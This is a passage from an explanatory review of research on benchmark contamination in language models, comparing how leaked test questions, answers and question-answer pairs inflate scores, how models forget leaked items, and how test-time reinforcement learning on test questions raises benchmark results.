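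They trained their models on 325 billion tokens, of which 5% came from existing translations. Before adding leaked material, they removed about 10% of the test items because the source or target already overlapped heavily with the training data. They then saved checkpoints of a clean model and continued training from these with the leaked material mixed in. This let them run 42 conditions for each model size without training from scratch each time.

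BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation. Leaking the source texts together with their reference translations raised BLEU by up to 30 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and about 9 in the smaller one. Leaking only the sources or only the translations changed BLEU slightly, raising it for some languages and lowering it for others. A learned measure of translation quality showed the same pattern.

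The table gives the average change from the clean model in each study. Dubey's figures are averages over the 16 combinations. The figures from Kocyigit and colleagues are averages over 13 language pairs for the larger model, with leaks after 90% of training. A dash means the researchers did not test the condition.

| Test and measure | Clean score | Similar text | Questions only | Answers only | Questions and answers |
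|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey: 25 tasks, accuracy | varies | +4.4 | +4.4 | – | – |
| Jiang and colleagues: SQuAD, F1 | 9.1 | – | +0.7 | – | +2.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues: news summaries, ROUGE-1 | 24.8 | – | +2.1 | – | +4.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues: SST-2, accuracy | 48.3 | – | +6.6 | – | +2.7 |
| Jiang and colleagues: MMLU, accuracy | 22.9 | – | +0.2 | – | +0.3 |
| Kocyigit and colleagues: BLEU, 1 copy | 22.5 | – | −0.2 | −0.1 | +2.0 |
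| Kocyigit and colleagues: BLEU, 10 copies | 22.5 | – | −0.2 | +0.5 | +8.0 |
| Kocyigit and colleagues: BLEU, 100 copies | 22.5 | – | −0.3 | +1.1 | +14.6 |

Even 100 copies of the source sentences did not raise the average score. Leaked targets may have had a slight effect, since 100 copies of them raised the score for 11 of the 13 language pairs.

A leaked sentence and its translation are also good training material for translation, so the gains could reflect real improvement. To check this, Kocyigit and colleagues leaked only the 2023 test from WMT, an annual translation competition, and then scored the models on both the 2023 and 2024 tests. Real improvement should raise scores on both tests, while score inflation should appear only on the 2023 test.

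They report scores from both years for four pairs of European languages. With 100 copies of sources and targets together, the larger model gained an average of 16.0 BLEU on the leaked 2023 test and 2.7 on the new 2024 test. Most of the gain on the 2023 test was score inflation, although some was real. With targets alone, the gains were 1.3 and 0.4. With sources alone, the model lost 0.5 points on the 2023 test and gained 0.1 on the 2024 test. The comparison isn't exact, because the two tests contain different material and a BLEU point doesn't mean the same thing at every level of quality. But an error of a point or two would not change the conclusion about leaked pairs.

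This check also addresses the format problem in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, because a model that had only learned the prompt format would have done better in both years.

Kocyigit and colleagues found that leaked pairs had no measurable effect in Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, three languages they had left out of the training data. With 100 copies of the leaked pairs, the model scored 1.3 on Yoruba-to-English translation, against 1.4 for the clean model. A model needs some ability at a task before leaked answers help, as with GPT-2 on MMLU.

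### When questions and answers leak separately

A benchmark's questions and answers may be in separate files, so a model can train on both without seeing which answer belongs to which question. Kocyigit and colleagues simulated this by inserting each source sentence and its translation into the training data as separate, unlabelled texts. They placed the two texts either at different points in the data or in the same *batch*, a group of texts processed together before each update to the model.

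Leaking the source and target sentences as separate texts inflated scores more than leaking the targets alone and less than leaking the sentences in pairs, whether or not the two texts shared a batch. Inflation was greater when they did. Adding the source sentences to the leaked targets increased inflation more in the larger model, especially when the two texts were far apart. A model that can already translate may be able to match the two texts itself, and a larger model should be better at this.

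The evidence is thin, however. Kocyigit and colleagues tested these versions with only one copy of each text, and even leaked pairs added only about 2 BLEU. They trained each version once and report that scores for individual languages vary between checkpoints. Dubey's reruns show that a single sample can easily produce a small difference of this kind.

Yang and colleagues looked for the same effect in program code and didn't find it. They searched the training data of two language models for functions in different programming languages that do the same job but appear in separate files. The models translated these functions no better than versions with altered names. The code came from ordinary software projects, so nobody controlled how many copies there were or how far apart they appeared in training.

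Answers that leak without their questions can also affect a model's predictions. In speech recognition, the recording is the question and the transcript is the gold answer. *Librispeech* is a set of recorded book passages. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) describes language models pretrained on the books that contain its test sentences. These models became better at predicting the leaked sentences and worse at predicting others. A control model trained on 82 other books from the same collection improved only slightly on either, so the effect didn't come from training on more books. A speech recogniser that uses a contaminated model may therefore favour the correct transcript, even though the model was never trained on the recording.

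### Code and mathematics

Yang and colleagues' study also comes closest to testing leaked questions on coding benchmarks. They compared four kinds of leak (inputs only, outputs only, both but unpaired, and input-output pairs) on three tasks: translating code, writing code from a description, and describing what code does.

Yang and colleagues first trained two small models, a 125-million-parameter RoBERTa and a 150-million-parameter GPT-2, on pretraining data that contained the leaks. They then trained the models on up to 100,000 examples of each task. After that, no kind of leak made a significant difference, including leaked pairs. When they skipped the task training, leaked pairs raised GPT-2's score for translating Java into C# from 21.0 to 34.8 on a measure similar to BLEU, so the task training had evidently hidden the effect. They did not repeat this check with leaked inputs only, so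 the experiments on small models provide little evidence about leaked questions.

The results for larger models are more useful. Yang and colleagues used a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters and StarCoder, a code model with 15.5 billion, whose training data they could search. For the inputs-only condition, they took 100 functions per programming language from that data as questions and wrote new translations and descriptions by hand as answers. As a control, they renamed variables and functions in the same items so that the models had not seen those exact versions.

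With only the inputs leaked, scores were between 4% lower and 3% higher than on the control items. With leaked pairs, they were 6% to 22% higher. Describing Java functions is one of the few tasks tested under both conditions. On a measure of overlap with the reference description, LLaMA scored 36.4 on leaked inputs and 37.1 on the renamed versions. With leaked pairs, the corresponding scores were 45.3 and 39.6.

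The renamed items are an imperfect control. In the experiment with separate inputs and outputs, one of LLaMA's scores for translating Python into Java was 24.8 on the leaked items and 26.5 on the renamed ones, with a spread between runs of less than 0.1. Yang and colleagues report p = 1.000 for this difference. They describe their test as two-sided, but that value fits a one-sided test only for higher scores on leaked items. Renaming alone seems able to shift a score by about 7%, as much as the smaller effects they found for leaked pairs. They also measured how closely the output resembled the reference, not whether the code worked, so the effect on a benchmark like HumanEval could differ.

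*DCR* (2025) reports a mathematics result that seems to conflict with the others. Training a small model on GSM8K test material without labelled answers doubled its accuracy to 13.65%. Adding the labelled answers lowered it to 12.13%. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the difference is 20 questions, which could easily be chance. The doubling is too large to be chance, but a model that weak at arithmetic might have gained as much from any other school mathematics problems. The same doubt applies to the gains that Hu and colleagues reported on GSM8K after training on the questions alone.

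Most other experiments on reasoning benchmarks leak questions and answers together. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), for instance, copies of the MATH test in pretraining raised scores on that test but not on altered versions of its problems. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has a "test prompt" condition, but it adds task descriptions and worked examples to the training data, not test questions alone. No published experiment appears to compare the effects of training on test questions, similar questions and question-answer pairs on a reasoning benchmark.

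### How far the results apply

Leaked pairs raised scores more than leaked questions in most of the tests where the models had some ability at the task. SST-2 and GSM8K are the exceptions, but the models were so weak on both that these results are weak evidence about which kind of leak raises scores more. Only two studies, Dubey and Kocyigit et al., could separate score inflation from domain adaptation, and neither detected inflation from leaked questions.

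These two studies cover only classification and translation. In both tasks, one test item rarely contains the answer to another, though this may happen in a benchmark of factual knowledge. Jiang and colleagues' MMLU experiment might have shown an effect from such overlap if the model had been more capable.

The timing of the leaks probably didn't hide an effect in Dubey's experiments. Kocyigit and colleagues found that inflation from leaked pairs fades as training continues. In one case, a jump of about 70 BLEU shrank to about 40 after another 100,000 training steps. Dubey's models saw the test texts at the end of their training, followed by at most 100 labelled examples, so any benefit had little time to fade. In real pretraining, leaks are more likely to be scattered throughout the data. Leaked pairs did the most damage in Kocyigit and colleagues' experiments when they were scattered this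 way, but leaked sources alone still produced no consistent inflation.

Model size is a larger uncertainty. With 100 late copies of leaked pairs, the average gain was 5.2 BLEU in the 1-billion-parameter model and 14.6 in the 8-billion-parameter one. With sources alone, the changes were +0.1 and −0.3, so leaked questions showed no sign of becoming more harmful with size over this range. But the strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than any of these, and many have had reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which none of these experiments included. If larger models are better at matching questions with answers that leaked elsewhere, a leaked question may matter more in a model whose training data also contains the answer key.

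## Experiments that measure how far leaked answers raise scores

It is hard to measure how much a leaked answer raises a model's score on an ordinary benchmark, because the model can often work out the answer or guess it from general knowledge. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks that no model can solve from the question alone.

Each task is a database query or a short Python function with one value missing, such as the cut-off in a filter that keeps only records above a certain score. The model is given a description of the task, four candidate values and an arbitrary code called a key, and must pick the value that a private registry assigns to that key. A program inserts the chosen value and counts the result as correct only if it gives the right output on all the hidden data. Singh kept only tasks where exactly one of the four values passes this test. The question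 contains no clue to the registry's choice, so a model that hasn't trained on the answer can only guess, even if it has trained on the question text.

For each model and type of task, Singh trained two *adapters*, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Singh trained adapter A on the registered values for half of the 1,024 tasks and adapter B on the values for the other half. Singh then tested both adapters on all the tasks, so every task had one score from an adapter that had trained on its answer and one from an adapter that hadn't. The whole gain from training on the answers is score inflation, because comparing each task with itself rules out differences in difficulty, and giving both adapters the same amount of material in the same formats rules out general practice.

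| Model and task | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain in points | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 4% |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 6% |

The last column comes from the inflation formula, with $c = 1$ and $p$ set to the unexposed accuracy. Recall was low, considering that each registered value appeared 64 times in an adapter's training data and that the loss covered only the answer. The test settings are probably part of the reason. Singh applied the adapters at reduced strength, with scale factors between 0.28 and 0.44, and the models sampled their answers at random instead of always giving the most probable one. These settings also differed between the four rows, so the table doesn't show whether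 larger models gain more. It shows that leaked answers alone can raise a score, but the size of the gain is a poor guide to what would happen on other benchmarks.

### How many copies it takes

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test's 5,000 competition problems and their full worked solutions. (The paper first appeared as *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*.) The total amount of training text was fixed for each model size, so every extra copy replaced some web text.

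Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test did about as badly as clean models, which solved almost nothing. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply, and the most contaminated models came close to 100%. These are very large amounts of contamination. The test is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up 2% of the roughly 6.9 billion tokens used to train the largest model, and 20% of the smallest model's training data.

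The loss on the solutions responded much sooner. For each number of copies $R$, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

$$L(C, R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\, C^{-\alpha(R)},$$

where $L$ is the loss on the gold solutions, $C$ is the computing power used in training, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however much computing power was available. The estimate of $E$ was 3.594 for clean training data and 0.035 with 316 copies. Almost every model trained on even a single copy had a loss below 3.594. Taken literally, one copy of the test was worth more than unlimited training on clean text. But this extrapolates from five small models, and it concerns how well they predict particular solutions. One copy did nothing for their scores.

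Loss can fall long before scores rise because a model that relies on memory has to reproduce a long solution without departing from it. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it has a 13% chance of reproducing 200 tokens correctly. At 0.999, the chance is 82%. For the same reason, random sampling reduces accuracy more on longer memorised solutions. With 316 copies, sampling randomly instead of always choosing the most probable token cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

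Learning a multiple-choice answer takes far fewer copies, since the model only has to assign the right option a higher probability than the others. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, into the pretraining data of models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Each question appeared with its correct answer between four and 144 times. After removing near-duplicates, they held out another 10,000 questions from the same benchmarks, so the difference between scores on the leaked and held-out questions measures score inflation.

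The 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 52.1% on the held-out questions, 67.6% on those it had seen four times and 95.4% on those it had seen 144 times. The smallest model scored 42.2%, 48.1% and 96.5%. The inflation formula implies that, after four copies, the larger model recalled about a third of the answers it would otherwise have missed, and the smallest recalled about a tenth.

### How models forget leaked answers

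Those runs used 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that the 2022 *Chinchilla* study recommended for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. Developers now often train on far more text, and Bordt and colleagues found that the extra text reduces score inflation. When a 124-million-parameter model trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 points. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, they could detect no gain.

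To see why, they put all the leaked questions into one early stretch of training and then continued on clean text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still did better on the leaked questions than on held-out ones. After 12.5 billion, that advantage was gone, even for questions it had seen 144 times. Forgetting depended on new text, since part of the effect on the loss never went away when the later training repeated the same 100 million tokens.

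Forgetting also occurred in a larger model, OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of each of four benchmarks partway through its training, and accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The 1-billion-parameter version lost its gain faster. The two models' forgetting curves matched closely if the larger model got 5.9 times as many tokens, which is also the ratio of their sizes.

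One cause of forgetting is *weight decay*, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. If the learning rate at step $t$ is $\gamma_t$ and the decay setting is $\lambda$, the direct contribution of an update made at step $t_1$ shrinks by step $t_2$ to a fraction

$$\prod_{t=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1 - \gamma_t \lambda)$$

of its original size. In Bordt and colleagues' tests, models forgot the leaked questions faster than this fraction fell. The fraction depends only on the training settings, so they could also calculate it for models they couldn't afford to train. They concluded that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The calculation for Llama assumes a decay setting of 0.1. An early update can also have indirect effects that outlast its own contribution, because it changes the starting point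 for every later one.

Leaked items can still inflate scores despite forgetting. OLMo-7B's scores on HellaSwag and PiQA were still inflated by about 2 points at the end of the experiment. Meta's high estimates of the gains for Llama 3 on the same two benchmarks were up to 14 and 8 points, respectively, even though the model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If those gains were real, the leaked items may have appeared so often, or so late in training, that the model did not forget them.

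Fine-tuning can also make a model forget a test it was trained on. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their contaminated models on MATH's separate training set. This reduced the loss on the test solutions for models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test, but increased it for models trained on more. On problems with changed numbers, which none of the models had been trained on, fine-tuning reduced the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The heavily contaminated models apparently improved at mathematics while losing the solutions they had memorised. A developer who saw only the worse result on the original test might conclude that the fine-tuning had failed.

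### The contamination paradox

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, a single copy of a test in the training data can matter more than unlimited computing power, while Bordt and colleagues found that a model can forget 144 copies. *The Contamination Paradox* (2025), by six of the researchers on the MATH study, attributes the difference to a model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive to memorise. The incentive is how much of the total training loss would disappear if the model memorised the test, and it depends on the *dose*, the share of training tokens that come from the benchmark.

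One copy of MATH makes up 0.02% of 6.9 billion training tokens, but its share of 15 trillion tokens is about 2,000 times smaller. If only the share mattered, a developer training on 15 trillion tokens would need over 200,000 copies to reach the 2% at which scores jumped. The real number would be lower because larger models memorise text that makes up a smaller share of their training data, but small-scale experiments can't show how much lower.

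*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea at a larger scale, using models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Some models trained on clean data. For the others, the researchers inserted test items, book passages and invented biographies, choosing at random which texts to include and how many copies of each, up to 256. As expected, models memorised less from the same number of copies when trained on 500 billion tokens, where those copies made up a smaller share of the data. The 8-billion-parameter models, which have more capacity, memorised more than the smaller ones. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test item was enough to raise accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and PopQA, a set of factual questions.

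Timing matters as well as dose. Wei and colleagues trained several 1-billion-parameter models with the same dose of the same inserted texts, but varied when the texts appeared in training. A model given the texts only in the first quarter no longer retained them by the end. A model given them only in the last quarter retained more than one given them throughout.

Bordt and colleagues' results differed slightly, with the highest inflation for questions whose copies were spread evenly through training and lower inflation for those whose copies clustered near the end. These late clusters were probably less concentrated than Wei and colleagues', because Bordt and colleagues scattered copies at random and compared the clusters that formed by chance, whereas Wei and colleagues put all the copies in one quarter of training. Both teams found the least memorisation of material from early in training.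 Real leaks are usually more scattered than these clusters, which is one reason not to assume that a model will forget them.

### Reworded questions

Even when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems without changing the numbers, no contaminated model solved more than 0.04% of them. In *LeakScale*, by contrast, the gains were almost unchanged when Singh paraphrased the tasks, at between 3.2 and 10.3 points. When he renamed the tables, columns and data fields, the gains were between 2.8 and 5.6 points.

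Wei and colleagues tried the reverse. They trained a model on several paraphrases of each inserted MMLU question, written by another model, instead of exact copies. The trained model couldn't answer the original questions.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that Singh's tasks have keys, and the key and the four candidate values stay the same in every rewording. One of the two training formats also left out the task description and gave only the key and the candidates, so the adapter could learn a direct link from key to value. An MMLU question has no such label, so if its wording changes, the model has to match the reworded question to the original.

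The biographies in *Hubble* support this explanation. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased biographies, and these models did answer questions about personal details, even in formats they hadn't seen. When the question gave only a person's name, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on many paraphrases did better than one trained on exact copies. The name identifies the person in every version of a biography, much as a key identifies one of Singh's tasks.

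But the two studies also differ in how they trained and tested their models. Singh fine-tuned capable models with a loss that covered only the answers, then tested them immediately. Wei and colleagues inserted their paraphrases during pretraining, where most of the loss on an item comes from its question. Models can also learn from reworded questions that have no key. Bordt and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gained over 20 points after training on rephrased benchmark questions. They left reworded questions out of their own experiments because they thought their models were too small to learn from them.

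Changing the format of a leaked question can lower scores more than changing its wording. In WinoGrande, a model chooses which of two things fills the blank in a sentence such as "The cup didn't fit in the box because the ___ was too big." Wei and colleagues inserted some items into the training data as complete sentences with the blank correctly filled in, and others as multiple-choice questions with their answers. The models did well in the format they had trained on, but in the other format they did worse on leaked items than on unseen ones. For items leaked as multiple-choice questions, accuracy on the fill-in version fell as the number of copies rose.

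### Other items from the same benchmark

WinoGrande's items come in pairs that differ by a word or two. In the example, changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the cup to the box. Wei and colleagues leaked only one item from each pair, and their models then did worse on the other item than on unrelated new items. The models had apparently learned which word belonged in a familiar sentence and gave that word even when it was wrong.

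On most benchmarks in *Hubble*, contaminated models did no better than clean models on items that hadn't leaked. They did slightly better on PopQA and in some HellaSwag tests, but worse on WinoGrande and in some other HellaSwag tests. Almost all the benefit of the leaks was therefore score inflation in the strict sense.

By contrast, Palavalli and colleagues found that training on other examples from the same datasets often raised scores about as much as training on leaked test examples. They continued the pretraining of GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and tested it on summarisation and question answering. They leaked the test examples in several forms, some with parts of the input masked and some with answers written by a model. The results suggest that much of the gain came from practice at the task.

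In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied the boundary between memory and practice more closely, using *semantic duplicates*. These are training items that pose the same underlying problem as a test item in different words, so a model that learns to solve one can solve the other. The researchers split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on either exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, then tested it on both halves.

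MuSR contains reasoning problems set in short stories, ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, and MBPP contains simple Python exercises. Where the table gives a range, the researchers tried several kinds of duplicate.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: leaked half | Exact copies: other half | Semantic duplicates: leaked half | Semantic duplicates: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% |
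| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

The model improved by over 20 points on MuSR items it had never seen, so it had learned how to do MuSR problems. It made no difference whether the training items were exact copies or new stories with the same structure. On MBPP, exact copies raised the score by 17 points on the leaked half and by only 2 on the other, so the model had mostly memorised answers. Semantic duplicates of MBPP items appeared to raise scores on both halves by 7 to 9 points, but each score had a standard error of over 3 points, so the gains could partly be chance. The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret because about half of that benchmark was already in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, so the model had already trained on some of the "unseen" puzzles.

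The gain on MuSR would persist on new MuSR items, so it is not score inflation as usually defined, but it would still mislead anyone who took the score as a measure of general reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues use *shallow generalization* for gains that extend to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that the gains do not extend to related benchmarks is limited. Training on MuSR did not raise Olmo 3's score on a set of detective mysteries, but the model had started at 28%, barely above the 24% expected from guessing. For ZebraLogic, they used a science test as the comparison rather than another logic benchmark. For MBPP, they used another coding benchmark, HumanEval, and the score there rose from 55% to 67% after training on semantic duplicates, which looks like a real improvement in programming.

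Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the texts in Olmo 3's training data that most resembled each benchmark without duplicating it. This gave no substantial gain on any of the three benchmarks, and they conclude that similarity of topic isn't enough to produce one. But the closest texts they found for MuSR were not much like its problems, so those texts were a poor in-domain control.

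The training answers may explain why practice helped so much more here than in *Hubble*. *Hubble* used items with short correct answers, while Spiesberger and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, write out its reasoning for every item. They also found that better teacher models produced larger gains on MuSR. Olmo 3 could learn a method from the written reasoning and apply it to other stories. A web page that gives only the letter of the correct option contains no such reasoning.

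In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues tried to imitate a realistic rate of contamination. They took four semantic duplicates of each MuSR item in the leaked half, mixed these 500 duplicates into 10,000 fine-tuning examples, and trained three models for ten passes. These models scored 13 to 17 points higher on the leaked half than models trained on clean data, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half. Part of Olmo 3's gap on the other half arose because the clean model got worse during training. On that half, exact copies raised the two Qwen models' scores about as much as semantic duplicates did, but barely raised Olmo 3's.

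The rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples came from MBPP, whose simple exercises appear in many forms in ordinary code. Spiesberger and colleagues found no semantic duplicates of MuSR items when they searched Olmo 3's training data.

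## Training on test questions with answers the model makes itself

A developer who has a benchmark's questions but not its answer key can train on answers from a model, either the one being trained or a stronger one. These answers are called *pseudo-labels* because the training procedure treats them as correct whether or not they are.

The inflation formula assumes that a recalled answer is correct, but a pseudo-label may be wrong. If a share $t$ of the pseudo-labels are correct, the score changes by

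$$c \times r \times (t - p),$$

where $c$ is again the share of items in the training data, $r$ the share of answers recalled and $p$ the accuracy without the leak. Gold answers are the case $t = 1$. With $c = 1$, $r = 0.5$ and $p = 0.6$, gold answers add 20 points, pseudo-labels that are 90% correct add 15, and pseudo-labels that are 50% correct cost 5. So this kind of training pays only if the pseudo-labels are more accurate than the model's usual answers.

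A model can often produce such labels itself by answering each question many times and keeping the most common answer. This works when its wrong answers vary enough that the correct answer is still the most common one.

### How test-time reinforcement learning works

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned this idea into a training method, test-time reinforcement learning. It trains a finished model on the questions of the test it is about to take:

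1. The model writes 64 responses to a question, sampled at random so that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the responses for training. Those that match the pseudo-label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO compares each reward with the others for the same question. It makes the better-rewarded responses more likely and the rest less likely.

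The updated model then answers the questions again, so the pseudo-labels can change during training. Zuo and colleagues made 10 passes through MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test, and 80 passes through the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model answered each AIME problem 64 times per pass, or 5,120 times in total.

One MATH-500 problem asks for how many integers $n$ greater than 1 the number $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. The answer is 7, one for each divisor of 24 except 1. It is easy to forget the exception and answer 8. Suppose 30 of the 64 responses give 7, 20 give 8, and 14 give other numbers. The pseudo-label is 7, and training makes the model more likely to answer 7. Now suppose 30 responses give 8 and 20 give 7. The pseudo-label is 8, so the 30 wrong responses get the reward, and training makes the 20 right ones less likely.

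In both cases the lead tends to grow. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, several of whom also worked on TTRL, calculated how fast this could happen. Let $s_k$ be the probability that the model gives the majority answer in round $k$. If each round trained fully towards its pseudo-label, the odds of that answer would rise by a constant factor:

$$\frac{s_{k+1}}{1 - s_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta} \, \frac{s_k}{1 - s_k}$$

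$\beta$ sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its previous behaviour. If the factor is 2, an answer that starts with a probability of 47% rises to 64%, 78% and then 88% over three rounds. Real updates move the probability in the same direction, but less far. The equation does not depend on whether the answer is right.

Most of the rewards can be right even when the pseudo-label is wrong. When Zuo and colleagues began training a Qwen2.5-Math model with 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards matched those the gold answers would have given. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them differed from the pseudo-label and correctly got a reward of 0.

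This figure makes the training signal look better than it is. Suppose ten of the 64 responses share one wrong answer, two are right, and the other 52 are scattered among other wrong answers. The rewards are correct for those 52 responses, or 81% of the total, but training reinforces the ten wrong responses that agree and makes the two right ones less likely.

### How much scores rise

Zuo and colleagues tested the method on the mathematics sets AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500, and on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. They trained a separate copy of the model for each benchmark, so each row of the table describes four trained models. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training, averaged over 16 random responses to each question.

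| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
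| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics are large, but AIME has so few problems that even the 27-point gain amounts to only about eight problems. On GPQA-Diamond, the changes range from −1.4 to +4.9 points. Each question has only four options, so wrong answers are more likely to coincide, and voting can't supply scientific facts the model doesn't know.

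Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 using the gold answers as labels, and TTRL scored almost as well. On this benchmark, keeping the answer key private would therefore give little protection against a developer willing to train on the questions.

The trained models also beat the majority vote of the original models. On AMC, a single response from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored over 20 points higher than the majority vote of 16 responses from the original. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the average score of 64 responses after training was higher than the majority-vote score of 64 responses before training on every benchmark tested.

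This is more than the sharpening equation can explain. If every question's majority answer stayed the same and training pushed its probability to 100%, the final accuracy would equal that of the original majority vote. To go higher, the model must improve on questions that the original vote got wrong. This most likely happens because training on some questions changes the model's answers to others.

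### Skill, sharpening or format

Part of the gain carries over to other tests. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark and found that its scores on the others also improved substantially, which they take as evidence against overfitting. A cleaner experiment by He and colleagues found something similar. They trained a small Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority-vote answers and tested it on AIME and AMC. Early in training, it did as well as or better than a model trained with gold answers. That experiment resembles an in-domain control, and it suggests that a developer could get at least some of TTRL's gain without using the test questions. Neither team used the same test to compare training on its questions with training on other problems, so it is still unknown how much of the gain is score inflation.

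The improvement that carries over may not be new mathematical skill. TTRL shortened Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses to the easiest MATH-500 problems from about 2,300 tokens to 600, and its accuracy on them rose from 26% to 71%. Before training, the model had scored higher on problems of medium difficulty (36%) than on the easiest ones, so these scores were a poor measure of its ability. It was probably failing to stop or to give its answer in the required form.

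A later study, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), allows a rough check. It applied TTRL to versions of some of the same models that had already been instruction-tuned to follow a chat format. The two studies used slightly different sampling settings.

| Starting model, tested on MATH-500 | Before | After TTRL |
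|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, not instruction-tuned (Zuo and colleagues) | 32.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, instruction-tuned (Wang and colleagues) | 73.2% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not instruction-tuned (Zuo and colleagues) | 60.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned (Wang and colleagues) | 74.0% | 79.5% |

TTRL raised the smaller model to almost the same score its instruction-tuned version had before TTRL. Ordinary instruction tuning could therefore have produced most of the 40-point gain. TTRL added about 5 points to the model that was already instruction-tuned.

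Sharpening accounts for much of the rest. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, the average score over random responses doubled, as the table of gains shows. But when the model always chose the most probable token, it scored 20.0% both before and after training. Its random responses had moved closer to the answers it already gave this way. The 7-billion-parameter version did improve when it always chose the most probable token, from 16.7% to 43.3%.

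He and colleagues studied sharpening one question at a time by training a model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, with a reward for confidence in place of the majority vote. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's existing answer, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. They then trained the model on each of six problems where it mostly rewarded its own wrong responses, and it began to solve two other problems. These were the same two that had changed from wrong to right before, so their answers were evidently easy to change. This can hardly be called learning mathematics, since the model practised wrong answers, but it shows how a model can come to solve questions that its first vote got wrong.

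### Answers already memorised in pretraining

A model may also have seen the gold answers in pretraining, so the responses that win the vote could be recalled from the answer key. If so, TTRL would raise $r$, the share of leaked answers that the model recalls, without any new leak.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that this is a real danger for the Qwen2.5 models. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

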